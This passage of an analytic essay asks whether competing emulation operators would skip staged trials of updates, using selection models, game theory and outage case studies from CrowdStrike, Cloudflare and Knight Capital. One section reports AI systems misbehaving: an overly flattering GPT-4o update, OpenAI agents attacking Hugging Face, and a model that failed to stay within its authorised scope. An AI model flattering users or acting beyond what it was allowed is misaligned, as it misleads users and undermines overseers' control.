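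A clan can count as "destroyed" even if some of its archives survive. If a clan near subsistence cannot work for a few days, it may be unable to pay its rent, and rivals may take over its hardware before it recovers. Its saved copies would then have no hardware to run on. Poverty could therefore make a temporary breakdown permanent, which would raise p and make skipping the wait less successful.

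The assumed gain of 1 percent per update is also on the high side. In the three-day example, waiting 0.365 days set a clan back by only about 0.11 percent per update, even when development had to stop, so hasty clans would gain only if the chance of a fatal flaw was below 0.11 percent. With a 30-day wait, that limit would be about 0.9 percent. Fast canaries therefore protect careful clans from selection as long as updates arrive slowly. If kilo-ems produced an update every subjective week and stopped for a subjective year to test it, they would miss nearly all of their rivals' improvements, and the limit would return to almost 1 percent. These limits roughly double if canaries catch only half of the fatal flaws, because careful clans then sometimes fail too.

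Selection also takes time. Suppose many hasty clans together start with 1 percent of the hardware, gain 1 percent per update and face a 0.1 percent risk each time. They would need about 510 updates to reach half of the hardware. At three days per update, this would take more than four years, but Hanson suggests that the emulation era might last only a year or two. At one update per subjective week, kilo-ems would reach half in less than four days, though they could hardly keep improving that fast.

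Assadi makes a related point about modern societies, where many practices survive even though they seem to be a competitive handicap. His example is countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suggests that one reason is that technology now changes too quickly for selection to spread the practices best suited to any one stage. Early emulation economies might be similar. If the kinds of update and their dangers changed every few months, a policy of skipping trials could stop being an advantage before it had spread.

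### Flaws that clans share

So far, we have assumed that each clan's risk is independent. If 1,000 hasty clans each face a separate 0.1 percent risk per update, about 370 will be left after 1,000 updates. If they all use the same updates and a fatal flaw harms every kind of mind, there is a 37 percent chance that all 1,000 survive and a 63 percent chance that none do. The average number of survivors is the same in both cases, as it is with independent and correlated breakdowns among workers.

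Sharing also makes a long run of luck dangerous. If the hasty clans start with 1 percent of the hardware and no fatal flaw appears in 1,000 updates, they end up with 99.5 percent of it, so the next fatal flaw stops almost the whole economy.

*Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) shows how much selection depends on whether individuals share the same risk. In its example, each generation has an 80 percent chance of sunshine and a 20 percent chance of rain. An individual can bet on sunshine, which produces three offspring in sunshine and none in rain, or bet on rain, which does the reverse. Betting on sunshine produces more offspring on average, at 2.4. But if everybody has the same weather, a population that always bets on sunshine dies out the first time it rains. The population that grows fastest in the long run is one whose members bet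 on sunshine 80 percent of the time, and it multiplies by about 1.8 per generation. If each individual has its own weather, a population that always bets on sunshine grows fastest.

An operator could spread its risk in the same way by keeping some copies on the old version. Suppose a hasty clan holds back a tenth of its copies at each update. It then gains 0.9 percent per update instead of 1 percent, but a fatal flaw leaves it with a tenth of its members. If the risk of such a flaw is 0.1 percent per update, the clan can expect one in 1,000 updates. With exactly one, it ends up about 770 times larger than if it had waited. Allowing for any number of flaws, it has a 98 percent chance of ending up larger than if it had waited. A clan that holds nothing back has only a 37 percent chance of surviving all 1,000 updates.

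However, when there are many clans and their flaws are independent, those without a reserve do better as a group. Their expected size is 7,700 times what it would have been, compared with about 3,200 times for clans with a reserve. Selection would then favour clans that keep no firebreak at all. When all clans share the same flaws, selection favours the reserve over a long enough period, but clans without one may take over most of the hardware before the first shared failure.

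The length of the period matters in biological models too. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) simulates populations with an average growth rate of 0.5 percent per generation. When bad generations were severe enough, these populations almost certainly died out. Their expected size still grew, because a few exceptional populations dominated the average. In another simulation, individuals could divide their offspring between a usually good but sometimes disastrous habitat and a steady but poor one. Using both habitats gave the best chance of survival, but the best division depended on how many generations the researchers counted. The paper also finds that populations survive much better when their members live in different places and so have different luck.

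Emulations might begin with some dislike of shared risks. Robson and Orr (2021) argue from an evolutionary model that natural selection favours a stronger aversion to risks that affect everyone together than to those that affect individuals separately. If that is true of humans, their emulations would inherit this aversion, but competition between clans could weaken it in the years before a shared failure. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, found that risk-seeking strategies tended to win when 1,000 randomly generated strategies competed in each simulation. This supports the argument only slightly, because a bad choice in their model meant a smaller reward and could not destroy a whole population at once.

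The specialist suppliers in Bostrom's first scenario would be an obvious source of shared flaws. He expects mental modules that follow a common standard to work together more productively, which would encourage clans to adopt the same ones. If nearly every clan rented its arithmetic module from one company, a patch from that company could reach them all in a day. A clan could test all its own updates and still fail because of a supplier's update it didn't know about. Hanson assumes that operators could make only limited tweaks to minds, which leaves less room for such modules, but ordinary training methods and emulator software could spread just as widely.

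### Hanson's reply to Shulman

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson disputes the argument for superorganisms. He observes that successful species and organisations tend to share values closely within small units, such as a brain, a team or a firm, but much less on a large scale. He accepts that shared values help people act together, but doubts they help very much, since minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. Keeping values identical could also be expensive. Values may not occupy a separate part of the mind that an operator can copy from one worker to another, and they may drift apart as workers adapt to different circumstances. Minds remade to be more loyal to the group might also lose some mental agility.

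Most of this has little bearing on updates, because an operator can send the same patch to a million copies whether or not they share any values. But if differences in values are expensive to detect, as Hanson suspects, canary trials will be worse at revealing a gradual change of loyalty. Careful clans would then get less protection from the money they spend on trials, and hasty clans would lose less by skipping them.

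His objection to using a single template matters more. Shulman suggests that a superorganism could keep its values stable by using only short-lived copies of the same saved mind. Hanson replies that copies given different tasks will adapt to them, and that there may be no easy way to combine what they learn into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. A successful clan would then contain many specialised versions, which would give it some unplanned protection, because a flaw might disable its accountants but spare its engineers. But each version might need its own canaries, which would make careful testing more expensive and skipping it more tempting.

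Hanson also argues that property rights, contracts and trade could more cheaply achieve most of the coordination that Shulman attributes to shared values. Emulations could agree before their creation that their lives would end when they could no longer pay to live. He compares them to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land produced too little and have often lost out to others who used resources more efficiently. Less productive emulations would still lose their hardware, whether they gave it up for the group or because a contract required it, and this is the part of Shulman's argument that matters most for staged exposure.

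In a note added to the post, Hanson accepts that some emulations would naturally share values, because all the workers doing a certain range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained emulation. He sees no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. But a hidden flaw in the original emulation's training could stop all work on those tasks, even if its copies never formed anything like a superorganism.

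## What happened when real operators staged or skipped releases

Software companies already send single changes to millions of machines, and some have published detailed accounts of what happened when one went wrong. Most of these accounts include a reason for the hurry. If competition makes operators skip staging, rivals should appear among those reasons, or at least in the circumstances described. But operators might also hurry because of attackers, or skip staging because they think a change is too small to matter.

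### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that organisations install on their computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can stop malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do. However, a serious error there can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating Falcon. New program code went out in stages, first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everybody, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", data files that specify which suspicious behaviour the program should look for, went out without these stages. CrowdStrike designed it to respond to new threats "at operational speed".

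At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out one of these files. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites a Microsoft estimate that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but they included machines that hospitals and airlines depended on. Withdrawing the file did not fix many of the machines, because they crashed each time they restarted. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the usual number of machines were back online.

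CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which listed 21 inputs for a certain kind of check, and the program, which supplied only 20. All earlier tests and releases had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July file required a specific value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

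CrowdStrike had released this kind of content four times in March and April without trouble. It cites those releases, a stress test in March and an automatic checker as reasons for trusting the July file. But the checker also assumed there were 21 inputs, and the four earlier releases were no evidence about an input that none of them had used.

Neither report mentions rivals. They say CrowdStrike needed a fast channel because threats change quickly, but CrowdStrike also used it for routine updates. This file was one of them, meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques.

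One of the technical report's six findings is that every such update should go out in stages. New content now goes first to canary machines and then to wider and wider groups, with a wait after each step, and customers can choose when and where to receive it. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the new stages as complete by 6 August, 18 days after the crash, so the difficulty of building them was probably not why CrowdStrike hadn't staged these files before.

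### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries and protects website traffic through data centres in hundreds of cities. It too released new software in stages, but it sent configuration changes (the settings and data that control how the software behaves) to its whole network within seconds.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to tell automated visitors from human ones. It refreshes a file that the model relies on every few minutes because "bad actors change their tactics quickly" (Cloudflare, 2025). On the morning of 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that generates the file. The database began to return duplicate entries, which pushed the file past the 200 entries that the software could accept, and the software failed across the network. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and all services had recovered by 17:06 UTC. Cloudflare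 called the outage its worst since 2019.

The engineers had been making the database change gradually, but this did not contain the fault and made its cause harder to find. Every five minutes the system generated a new file, which was bad if it came from an updated part of the database and good otherwise. Good or bad, the file went to every machine, so the whole network kept failing and recovering, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

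An emulation operator could make the same mistake if its canaries wrote training material for the rest of the clan. Copies that had not received the update would still learn from those that had. To stop a fault from spreading, the operator would have to hold back the canaries' work as well as the update.

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had another global outage. Engineers were protecting customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. React's developers had given the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, according to TechInformed. The engineers first let Cloudflare's filters examine larger requests, a change they rolled out gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Cloudflare (2025) says the engineers did not need the tool at the time and that it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off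 everywhere at once.

Switching it off exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in the older of two versions of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles each request. For about 25 minutes on 5 December, the failure affected customers who accounted for 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. The engineers had staged the urgent change but not this one, which they thought was harmless.

Customers on the newer version of the proxy were unaffected, so the unfinished upgrade had accidentally limited the damage. Running two versions had given less protection in November, when the newer version returned errors and the older one gave every visitor the score of a likely bot. Websites that blocked bots would then have turned away many human visitors. Keeping some copies on an old version helps only if the fault does not affect that version too.

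After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to stop single updates from causing such widespread damage, but it had not finished the work by December. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) attributes the hurry in both cases to the need to stay ahead of attackers, but acknowledges that the ability to change the network almost instantly is "rarely necessary".

In May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had completed the changes. Most internal configuration updates now spread gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if it detects a problem. If a machine cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Before this project, teams could have staged their configuration changes, but each team would have needed to put in considerable effort. So the work of building a staged channel had discouraged staging, apart from any delay that staging would cause.

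Cloudflare has staged its releases without having to release less often. In one week, it began more than 50 releases of the system that runs customers' programs, with free customers receiving each change first. Later releases started before earlier ones had finished. This is good evidence that overlapping staged releases can work, at least when faults show up quickly.

### The server that Knight Capital missed

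Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The New York Stock Exchange planned to launch a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code so its customers could take part. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the result in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

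From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers each day. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The missed server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until it had filled the original order. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that made Power Peg stop, without retesting the function. The new code also reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

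When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth responded to the signal by starting Power Peg, which kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million on the shares it had bought and sold by mistake.

Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the failure, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still received the signal, which now started Power Peg on them too.

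An incomplete rollout caused the harm at Knight, so a gradual rollout is not always safer. Still, installing everything at once would not have helped if the technician had missed the same server. Knight installed the code in stages over five days, but the exchange's programme had not started, so the servers had no real orders of the new kind to process. The installation therefore taught Knight almost nothing about how the new function would behave, and it was not staged exposure in any useful sense. A better trial would have sent a few of the new orders through each server on the first morning.

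The failed repair is also a warning about returning to an old version. An emulation operator might restore copies from before an update after the copies' colleagues and customers had adapted to it. The restored copies could then interpret the same instruction differently from the updated ones.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its risk controls and how it developed and deployed software. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it mistakenly traded on test data, but it had only taken steps to prevent that particular mistake. By July 2013, Knight's parent company had merged with another trading firm. The SEC says that Knight had significant problems meeting its capital requirements after the disaster, but does not say that the disaster caused the merger.

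### Rivals, attackers and small changes

The four failures had different causes, but in each case the fault appeared almost as soon as the change met the right conditions.

| Release | Time until the operator stopped the main damage | Reason for the speed or timing | What a short trial would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | New threats, and trust in earlier tests | A few Windows computers with the new file |
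| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | Attackers who change tactics quickly | A few servers with the new file |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 25 minutes | A security flaw, and a belief that the second change was harmless | A few servers running the older proxy on real traffic |
| Knight, August 2012 | About 45 minutes | An exchange's launch date | Real orders on all eight servers |

None of the operators said in their reports that a competitor made them hurry. This is weaker evidence against competitive pressure than it looks, because a company explaining a disaster to its customers has little reason to say it was trying to beat a rival, and customers are more likely to excuse haste if it was meant to stop attackers. New attacks might also create competitive pressure, since customers who buy protection against them may well leave a company that is always a day late.

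But in 2017 the WannaCry and Petya attacks did hit Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. An organisation that spent three months testing the patch would still have been exposed when WannaCry struck in May.

The Knight case is the most likely of the four to have involved pressure from rivals. A broker that missed the first day of the exchange's programme might have lost orders to brokers that were ready. But the SEC's order doesn't say whether Knight worried about this. The immediate failures were a missed server and the lack of a second check, and waiting a week would not necessarily have fixed either.

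The companies' actions after the disasters are more informative than the reasons they gave. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both adopted staged exposure on their own initiative, and neither made it conditional on rivals doing the same. This would have been a strange choice if even a short delay would have lost them many customers. Competition did not prevent either company from staging its releases, so they could probably have done it before the disasters.

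The accounts also suggest that staging can disappear gradually. An operator builds a fast channel for emergencies, finds it convenient, and begins using it for releases that are not urgent. After hundreds of these releases cause no problems, the operator starts to treat the channel as safe. At one new file every five minutes, Cloudflare's bot detector would receive about 105,000 all-at-once updates a year. If one in 100,000 caused a global outage, an engineer could easily work there for months without seeing a reason to slow down.

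In the race and selection models, operators gain something by skipping the trial, but here they may gain almost nothing. They may skip it only because nobody has built a slower channel or asked whether the fast one is necessary. That problem would be easier to fix, because operators would give up little.

### Does competition make companies patch faster?

A few economists have tried to measure how competition affects the speed of software fixes. Arrah-Marie Jo studies web browsers, which are free, so their makers compete on quality instead of price. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, starts with a model in which some users never switch browsers and the rest divide themselves according to how secure each browser is. With n identical firms, each chooses a security level of

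s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

where B is the share of users who never switch, a is the revenue from each user, and φ sets how expensive security is. A monopolist spends nothing on security in this model, because it has no rival to lose users to. Two firms invest the most. With five firms, each chooses a level 20 percent lower than with two, because an improvement now attracts a smaller share of the users.

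The model predicts that adding rivals lowers security even though no firm gains by rushing. In the 2013 race model, going from two bitter and uninformed rivals to five reduced each team's safety by 60 percent. Security falls much less in this model, and firms lower it because they gain less from it rather than to move faster.

Jo then examined 586 browser vulnerabilities that researchers reported between 2007 and 2016. She measured how many days each browser's maker took to release a patch after learning of the flaw. She allowed for the severity and type of the flaw, the age of the browser and changes over time. With one fewer competitor in the market, a patch came about five days earlier. The effect was weaker for a company that dominated the market.

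About three quarters of these vulnerabilities affected Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the result depends heavily on one company. The vulnerabilities were also more severe than the average browser flaw. Still, a later version of the study, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), found the same pattern in data from 2009 to 2018.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, an earlier study by Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), points in the other direction. It compared flaws shared by different numbers of software makers. According to Jo, the study covered a large range of software between 2000 and 2003 and found that more competition led to higher quality, measured by how soon a patch appeared.

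But Arora and colleagues also found an effect from companies that shared the flaw without competing in the same market, which competition for customers can't easily explain. The first company to release a patch may reveal the flaw to attackers, who then try it on other companies' software. If so, some of the apparent pressure from rivals is again pressure from attackers.

Even if these studies agreed, we would learn little from them about staged exposure. A company can patch quickly because it started work sooner, employed more people or skipped its tests, and we can't tell which from patching time alone. Neither study measured how many patches were faulty or how many users received them first. If Jo is right, however, step 3 of the argument is wrong to assume that adding rivals automatically makes operators hurry.

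Theory offers some support for deliberately releasing early. In Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), *Sell First Fix Later*, the firm that offers its customers more value releases its product sooner, with more bugs, and then spends more on fixing them. Its customers get the product earlier and receive better support. This suggests that cheap repairs encourage early release, and cheap archives might have the same effect on emulation operators.

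None of this work measures how competition changes the length of a trial or the share of users in it. The direct evidence on those choices comes from case studies, and every infrastructure case here is a failure. Companies seldom publish detailed accounts of all-at-once releases that went well. The cases can show how skipping a trial leads to a correlated failure, but not how often this happens or how much more often it happens when competition is fierce.

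### AI developers point both ways

AI developers are a closer match for emulation operators in one respect, because a single update can change the behaviour of every copy of a model. They also compete much more openly.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered most ChatGPT conversations, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the new version had done well in automated evaluations and that a small group of users had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

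In this case the canary trial measured the wrong thing. People often enjoy flattery, so the fault may have made the results look better. An emulation that became too eager to please could pass a trial the same way if the operator mainly asked customers whether they were satisfied. Running the trial longer would help only if someone was checking for the harm.

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the clearest example of a developer adjusting its caution to its rivals. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the 2013 race model predicts when capabilities are public, which is that a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. But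 the change concerned developing models, not releasing an update to every user without a trial.

Events later that year suggest the opposite. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI first released its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations, and restricted the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

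By the end of September, OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This delay in a very competitive market fits the objection that competition does not always overcome caution. But much of this restraint followed a public disaster, as it did at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, so it is weaker evidence of what a developer would do after a long run of good luck.

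### Where emulated people would be different

The infrastructure failures all became obvious within minutes or hours. Even an hour-long trial might have prevented most of the damage, and an operator can usually wait that long. A disorder that took a month or a year to develop would need a much longer trial, and CrowdStrike's willingness to wait briefly between stages is no evidence that a clan would wait months. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a better guide to slow changes in personality or loyalty, although users noticed the flattery within days.

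Cloudflare's servers lost nothing important when they reverted to an old file, but a restored emulation would lose memories, which might include friendships and work that nobody else could reconstruct. An operator that counted that loss would have more reason than a software company to run trials.

Emulations could also help decide whether to accept an update. CrowdStrike's customers can now choose when to accept new content, but their computers cannot refuse it. An emulation that received an update first, as a canary, could report that something felt wrong before any measurement showed it, and other copies could refuse the update after talking to it. Knight's staff ignored 97 automatic messages, and warnings from colleagues might have been harder to ignore. However, a copy whose judgement the update had damaged might insist that it felt fine.

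The competitive pressure could be much stronger as well. A company that uses Cloudflare or CrowdStrike has to find another supplier and change its systems before it can leave. A delay that CrowdStrike would hardly notice might be too expensive for an emulation operator with very thin margins. Cloudflare took about five months after its November outage to finish changing how it released updates, and a clan in Hanson's economy could lose its rented hardware to a higher bidder in far less time.

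## Whether norms, contracts and liability could hold

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare adopted staged exposure after outages that their customers noticed within minutes and blamed on them. An emulation operator would feel less of that pressure if its bad updates mainly harmed other people. The cost model for a single operator assumed that the operator bears the whole loss, L. If it bears only a share b of the loss, staged exposure pays when

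p d b L > (1 − p) g Y T

The left side is the expected loss the operator would avoid by running a trial, and the right side is the expected gain it gives up by waiting T days.

The longest worthwhile wait is proportional to b. With the earlier numbers, it is 7.6 days for an operator that bears the whole loss, about 18 hours for one that bears 10 percent, and less than two hours for one that bears 1 percent. An operator of kilo-ems would run a trial of one subjective year, which takes 8.8 hours of clock time, only if it bore at least about 5 percent of the loss.

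### Why a clan might protect only itself

When an update leaves copies deluded, their operator loses their work, so b is close to 1 and the operator has a reason to run trials even if no rule requires them. Suppose instead that an update makes a clan's accountants 2 percent faster but more likely to overlook fraud. The accountants stay healthy and busy while their clients lose money, perhaps without finding out for years. The operator would have little reason to delay the update and even less to investigate it. It would check that the canaries were well and productive, but not what happened to their clients, so a longer trial would not help the clients.

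Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even their identical twins, so he expects clans, rather than individual copies, to borrow money and be liable for harm. This would raise b, because a copy paid near subsistence could not compensate a client, but a clan could draw on all its members' savings. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies may share responsibility much as a person remains responsible for what they did when younger.

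Cities in the late-medieval Low Countries used a similar arrangement to persuade creditors to lend. According to *Hunting for Hollanders* (Zuijderduijn, 2026), the cities made every citizen personally liable for the city's debts, so creditors could confiscate a travelling merchant's goods or even have the merchant imprisoned. A clan's clients could likewise claim against any of its members, wherever they worked. But this works best when the members who have to pay are not in trouble themselves. If one flaw disables the whole clan, its income stops just as the claims arrive.

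Loyalty within a clan would also do little to protect outsiders. *The Clan and the Corporation* (2015), a study of cooperation in China and Europe, argues that moral commitment within a group makes agreements there easier to enforce. A clan could probably hold its own members to a trial rule without much policing. However, Hanson expects favouritism within clans to be a bigger problem than family favouritism is today. A copy reviewing a client's complaint about another copy might be too ready to believe the accused copy.

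### When one clan's fault reaches another

Clans that work together can also weaken each other's reasons to be careful. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) explains why, using the example of two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening protects an airline from bags its own passengers check in, but not from bags transferred from the other airline's flights.

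In their example, screening costs 185 and an explosion costs 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of losing a plane to one of its own bags and a 10 percent chance of passing on a bag that destroys the other airline's plane. The table gives the expected cost to one airline.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 185 | 285 |
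| It does not screen | 200 | 280 |

Screening saves an airline 15 if the other airline also screens, but loses it 5 if the other does not, because a bag transferred from the other airline may still destroy the plane. The stable outcomes are that both airlines screen or that neither does, and each airline is 95 better off when both screen. An airline that expects the other to screen therefore does best to screen too, whereas in the race models a competitor gains by cutting its precautions while its rivals keep theirs.

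A canary trial protects a clan in the same limited way. It can catch a fault in the clan's own update, but not one that arrives through another clan's training files or mistakes. The number of careless clans matters most when a single fault can reach everybody. Because a bomb can destroy only one plane, adding more airlines hardly changes each airline's incentive to protect itself. But a computer virus can infect every machine on a network, and Kunreuther and Heal show that each owner's incentive to protect its machine falls towards zero as unprotected machines multiply.

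If each clan that skips its trials has a 0.5 percent chance of ruining any given neighbour, the benefit that each could get from its own trials falls by only 4 percent with ten such clans in the economy, but by 39 percent with 100 and more than 99 percent with 1,000. A flaw in shared training material could spread like the virus, while a copy that wrecked one customer's factory would be more like the bomb.

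The same thing can happen inside a clan. Kunreuther and Heal point to Barings, where a single trader in the Singapore branch destroyed the whole bank. If a clan's engineers and accountants chose their updates separately, engineers who expected the accountants to ruin the clan anyway might see little point in long trials.

The airline example can be solved cheaply by paying one airline just over 5. Screening would then be worthwhile for that airline whatever the other did, and the other would screen without being paid. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to unequal participants and works out when a change by some of them leads the rest to follow. Among clans, the obvious place to start would be the suppliers whose modules and training methods nearly everybody uses.

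Airlines could also refuse bags from any airline that did not screen, perhaps through their trade association. Clans could similarly refuse training files, software and hired workers from a clan that skipped its trials. They would have a reason to do so, because refusing would protect them directly as well as punish the careless clan.

### When rivals can keep a promise

If an operator can win customers from a careful rival by skipping a trial, expecting the rival to be careful is no longer enough to keep the operator careful. Suppose two operators choose in every round whether to stage their updates. Each earns 3 if both stage and 1 if both skip. If only one skips, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, each earns more by skipping whatever the other does, so both skip and earn 1.

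If the rounds continue indefinitely, the operators can make a conditional promise. Each stages its updates until the other skips, and from then on it skips too. Let δ be the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of income that arrives a round later. Keeping the promise is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round. The promise holds if

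3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

A round lasts as long as cheating can go undetected. If an operator's investments double in value every 30 days, as they might in an economy growing at the rate Hanson forecasts, income that arrives in 30 days is worth half as much as income today, so δ is 0.5 for a 30-day round. The promise holds only if rivals detect cheating within that time. If detection takes 60 days, δ is 0.25 and the promise fails. If it takes one day, δ is about 0.98, and the promise would hold even if an operator who cheated alone earned 88 instead of 5.

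This deadline is in clock time because investments grow by the clock. Kilo-em auditors would have plenty of time to look for evidence, since they would experience the period as decades. But an operator that might not survive has less reason to protect its future. If it has a 20 percent chance of going out of business each month whatever it does, the deadline falls to about 23 days. However, the example assumes that payoffs stay the same size from round to round. If they grew with the economy, future rounds would matter more and rivals would have longer to detect a cheat.

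Rivals might notice a skipped trial without seeing inside the clan. A 2 percent improvement raises the clan's output by only 0.002 percent if the operator first gives the update to 1,000 copies in a million, but by 2 percent overnight if it updates every copy. The operator could hide the jump by keeping its prices and sales the same, but then it would gain some extra profit without taking customers from its rivals.

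Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that help competing AI developers to cooperate on safety:

- They trust each other to cooperate.
- They gain a lot if everybody cooperates.
- They lose little if they cooperate and a rival does not.
- They gain little by cheating on a rival that cooperates.
- They lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

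In the repeated game, quick detection makes cheating less profitable and reduces how much trust the operators need. Suppose a rival will either keep the promise until somebody breaks it or skip every trial. If cheating takes 22 days to detect, staging is the better choice only if an operator thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that its rival is honest. That threshold falls to 15 percent if detection takes ten days, and to slightly more than 1 percent if it takes one day.

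Askell and colleagues think single-round games make cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that meet repeatedly can build trust and retaliate. They allow for an exception when technology advances so fast that the contest is effectively over after one round. In an emulation economy, clans that released weekly updates in an established trade would have many rounds, but a contest to staff a new trade might be over after one.

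They also acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage, because a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If a hasty operator earned less than 3 by skipping alone, neither operator would need a promise to keep it from skipping. Whether it would earn less depends largely on whether customers would leave over a delay of days or hours, and the evidence from CrowdStrike and Cloudflare suggests that many would not.

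### Four ways to enforce a trial

Operators and their customers could try to enforce staged exposure through pledges, contracts and insurance. Courts could add strict liability, which makes an operator pay for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

| Instrument | Who would notice a breach | Who would pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge | Other operators | The cheat, if others stop trusting it | Secret updates and new entrants |
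| Buyer's contract | The buyer or its auditor | The operator, through refunds or penalties | Buyers who ignore harm to others |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer first, then the operator through its premiums | One flaw that brings every claim at once |
| Strict liability | The injured person, who must prove the cause | The operator | Losses larger than its wealth |

### Conditional pledges

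A pledge is easy to make, but AI developers' pledges have not always been firm. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 promise that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would presumably have judged for itself whether a rival met those conditions. Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause, which shows that a developer can also withdraw a promise when its rivals catch up.

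Operators could honestly disagree about whether one of them had broken a pledge. An operator might call a training update a security patch, or count copies as canaries even though nobody was watching them. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may not know when to respond if there is no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it. They also note that some forgiveness can prevent a mistake from starting a cycle of distrust.

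Forgiving apparent breaches matters more as the number of operators grows. Suppose 100 clans pledge to stage their updates, and each has a 1 percent chance every month of breaking the pledge or appearing to. If one apparent breach ends the agreement, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving the month. If the agreement can survive five breaches, the chance is more than 99.9 percent. But a very tolerant agreement would also tempt clans to break the pledge.

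Skipping trials in retaliation would also be a dangerous punishment. If every clan did this, a single breach would end staged exposure across the economy, at a time when a correlated failure would be hardest to contain. Refusing to trade with the clan that cheated would hurt it without putting other clans' copies at risk.

An unknown clan would have less to lose from such a refusal. If a new mind proved good at some job, its operator could rent hardware, copy it a million times and skip every trial, having promised nothing. *A Theory of Community Formation and Social Hierarchy* (Athey, Calvano and Jha 2016) studies trust among people who can easily cheat their trading partners and leave. In its model, people remain loyal to smaller communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Clans might form similar circles and admit a newcomer only after it had built a record. Hanson expects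 the leading clans to know each other very well, which would make it harder for a familiar mind than for an anonymous trader to return under another name.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could use "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements. Two clans could give a treaty bot control over the channels that deliver their updates, so that neither could update its remaining copies until the observation period ended. To guard against hidden loopholes, the less skilled clan could design the bot and the more skilled one could inspect it, provided the less skilled clan could build a good enough bot. But if hundreds of clans used the same bot, a flaw in it could block an urgent patch for all of them or open all of their channels at once.

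Customers might also worry about what else the rivals had agreed to. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate against the public, for example by fixing prices, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination technology could help cartels. Rivals that promise to hold back every improvement for a year might be doing so more to save development costs than to improve safety.

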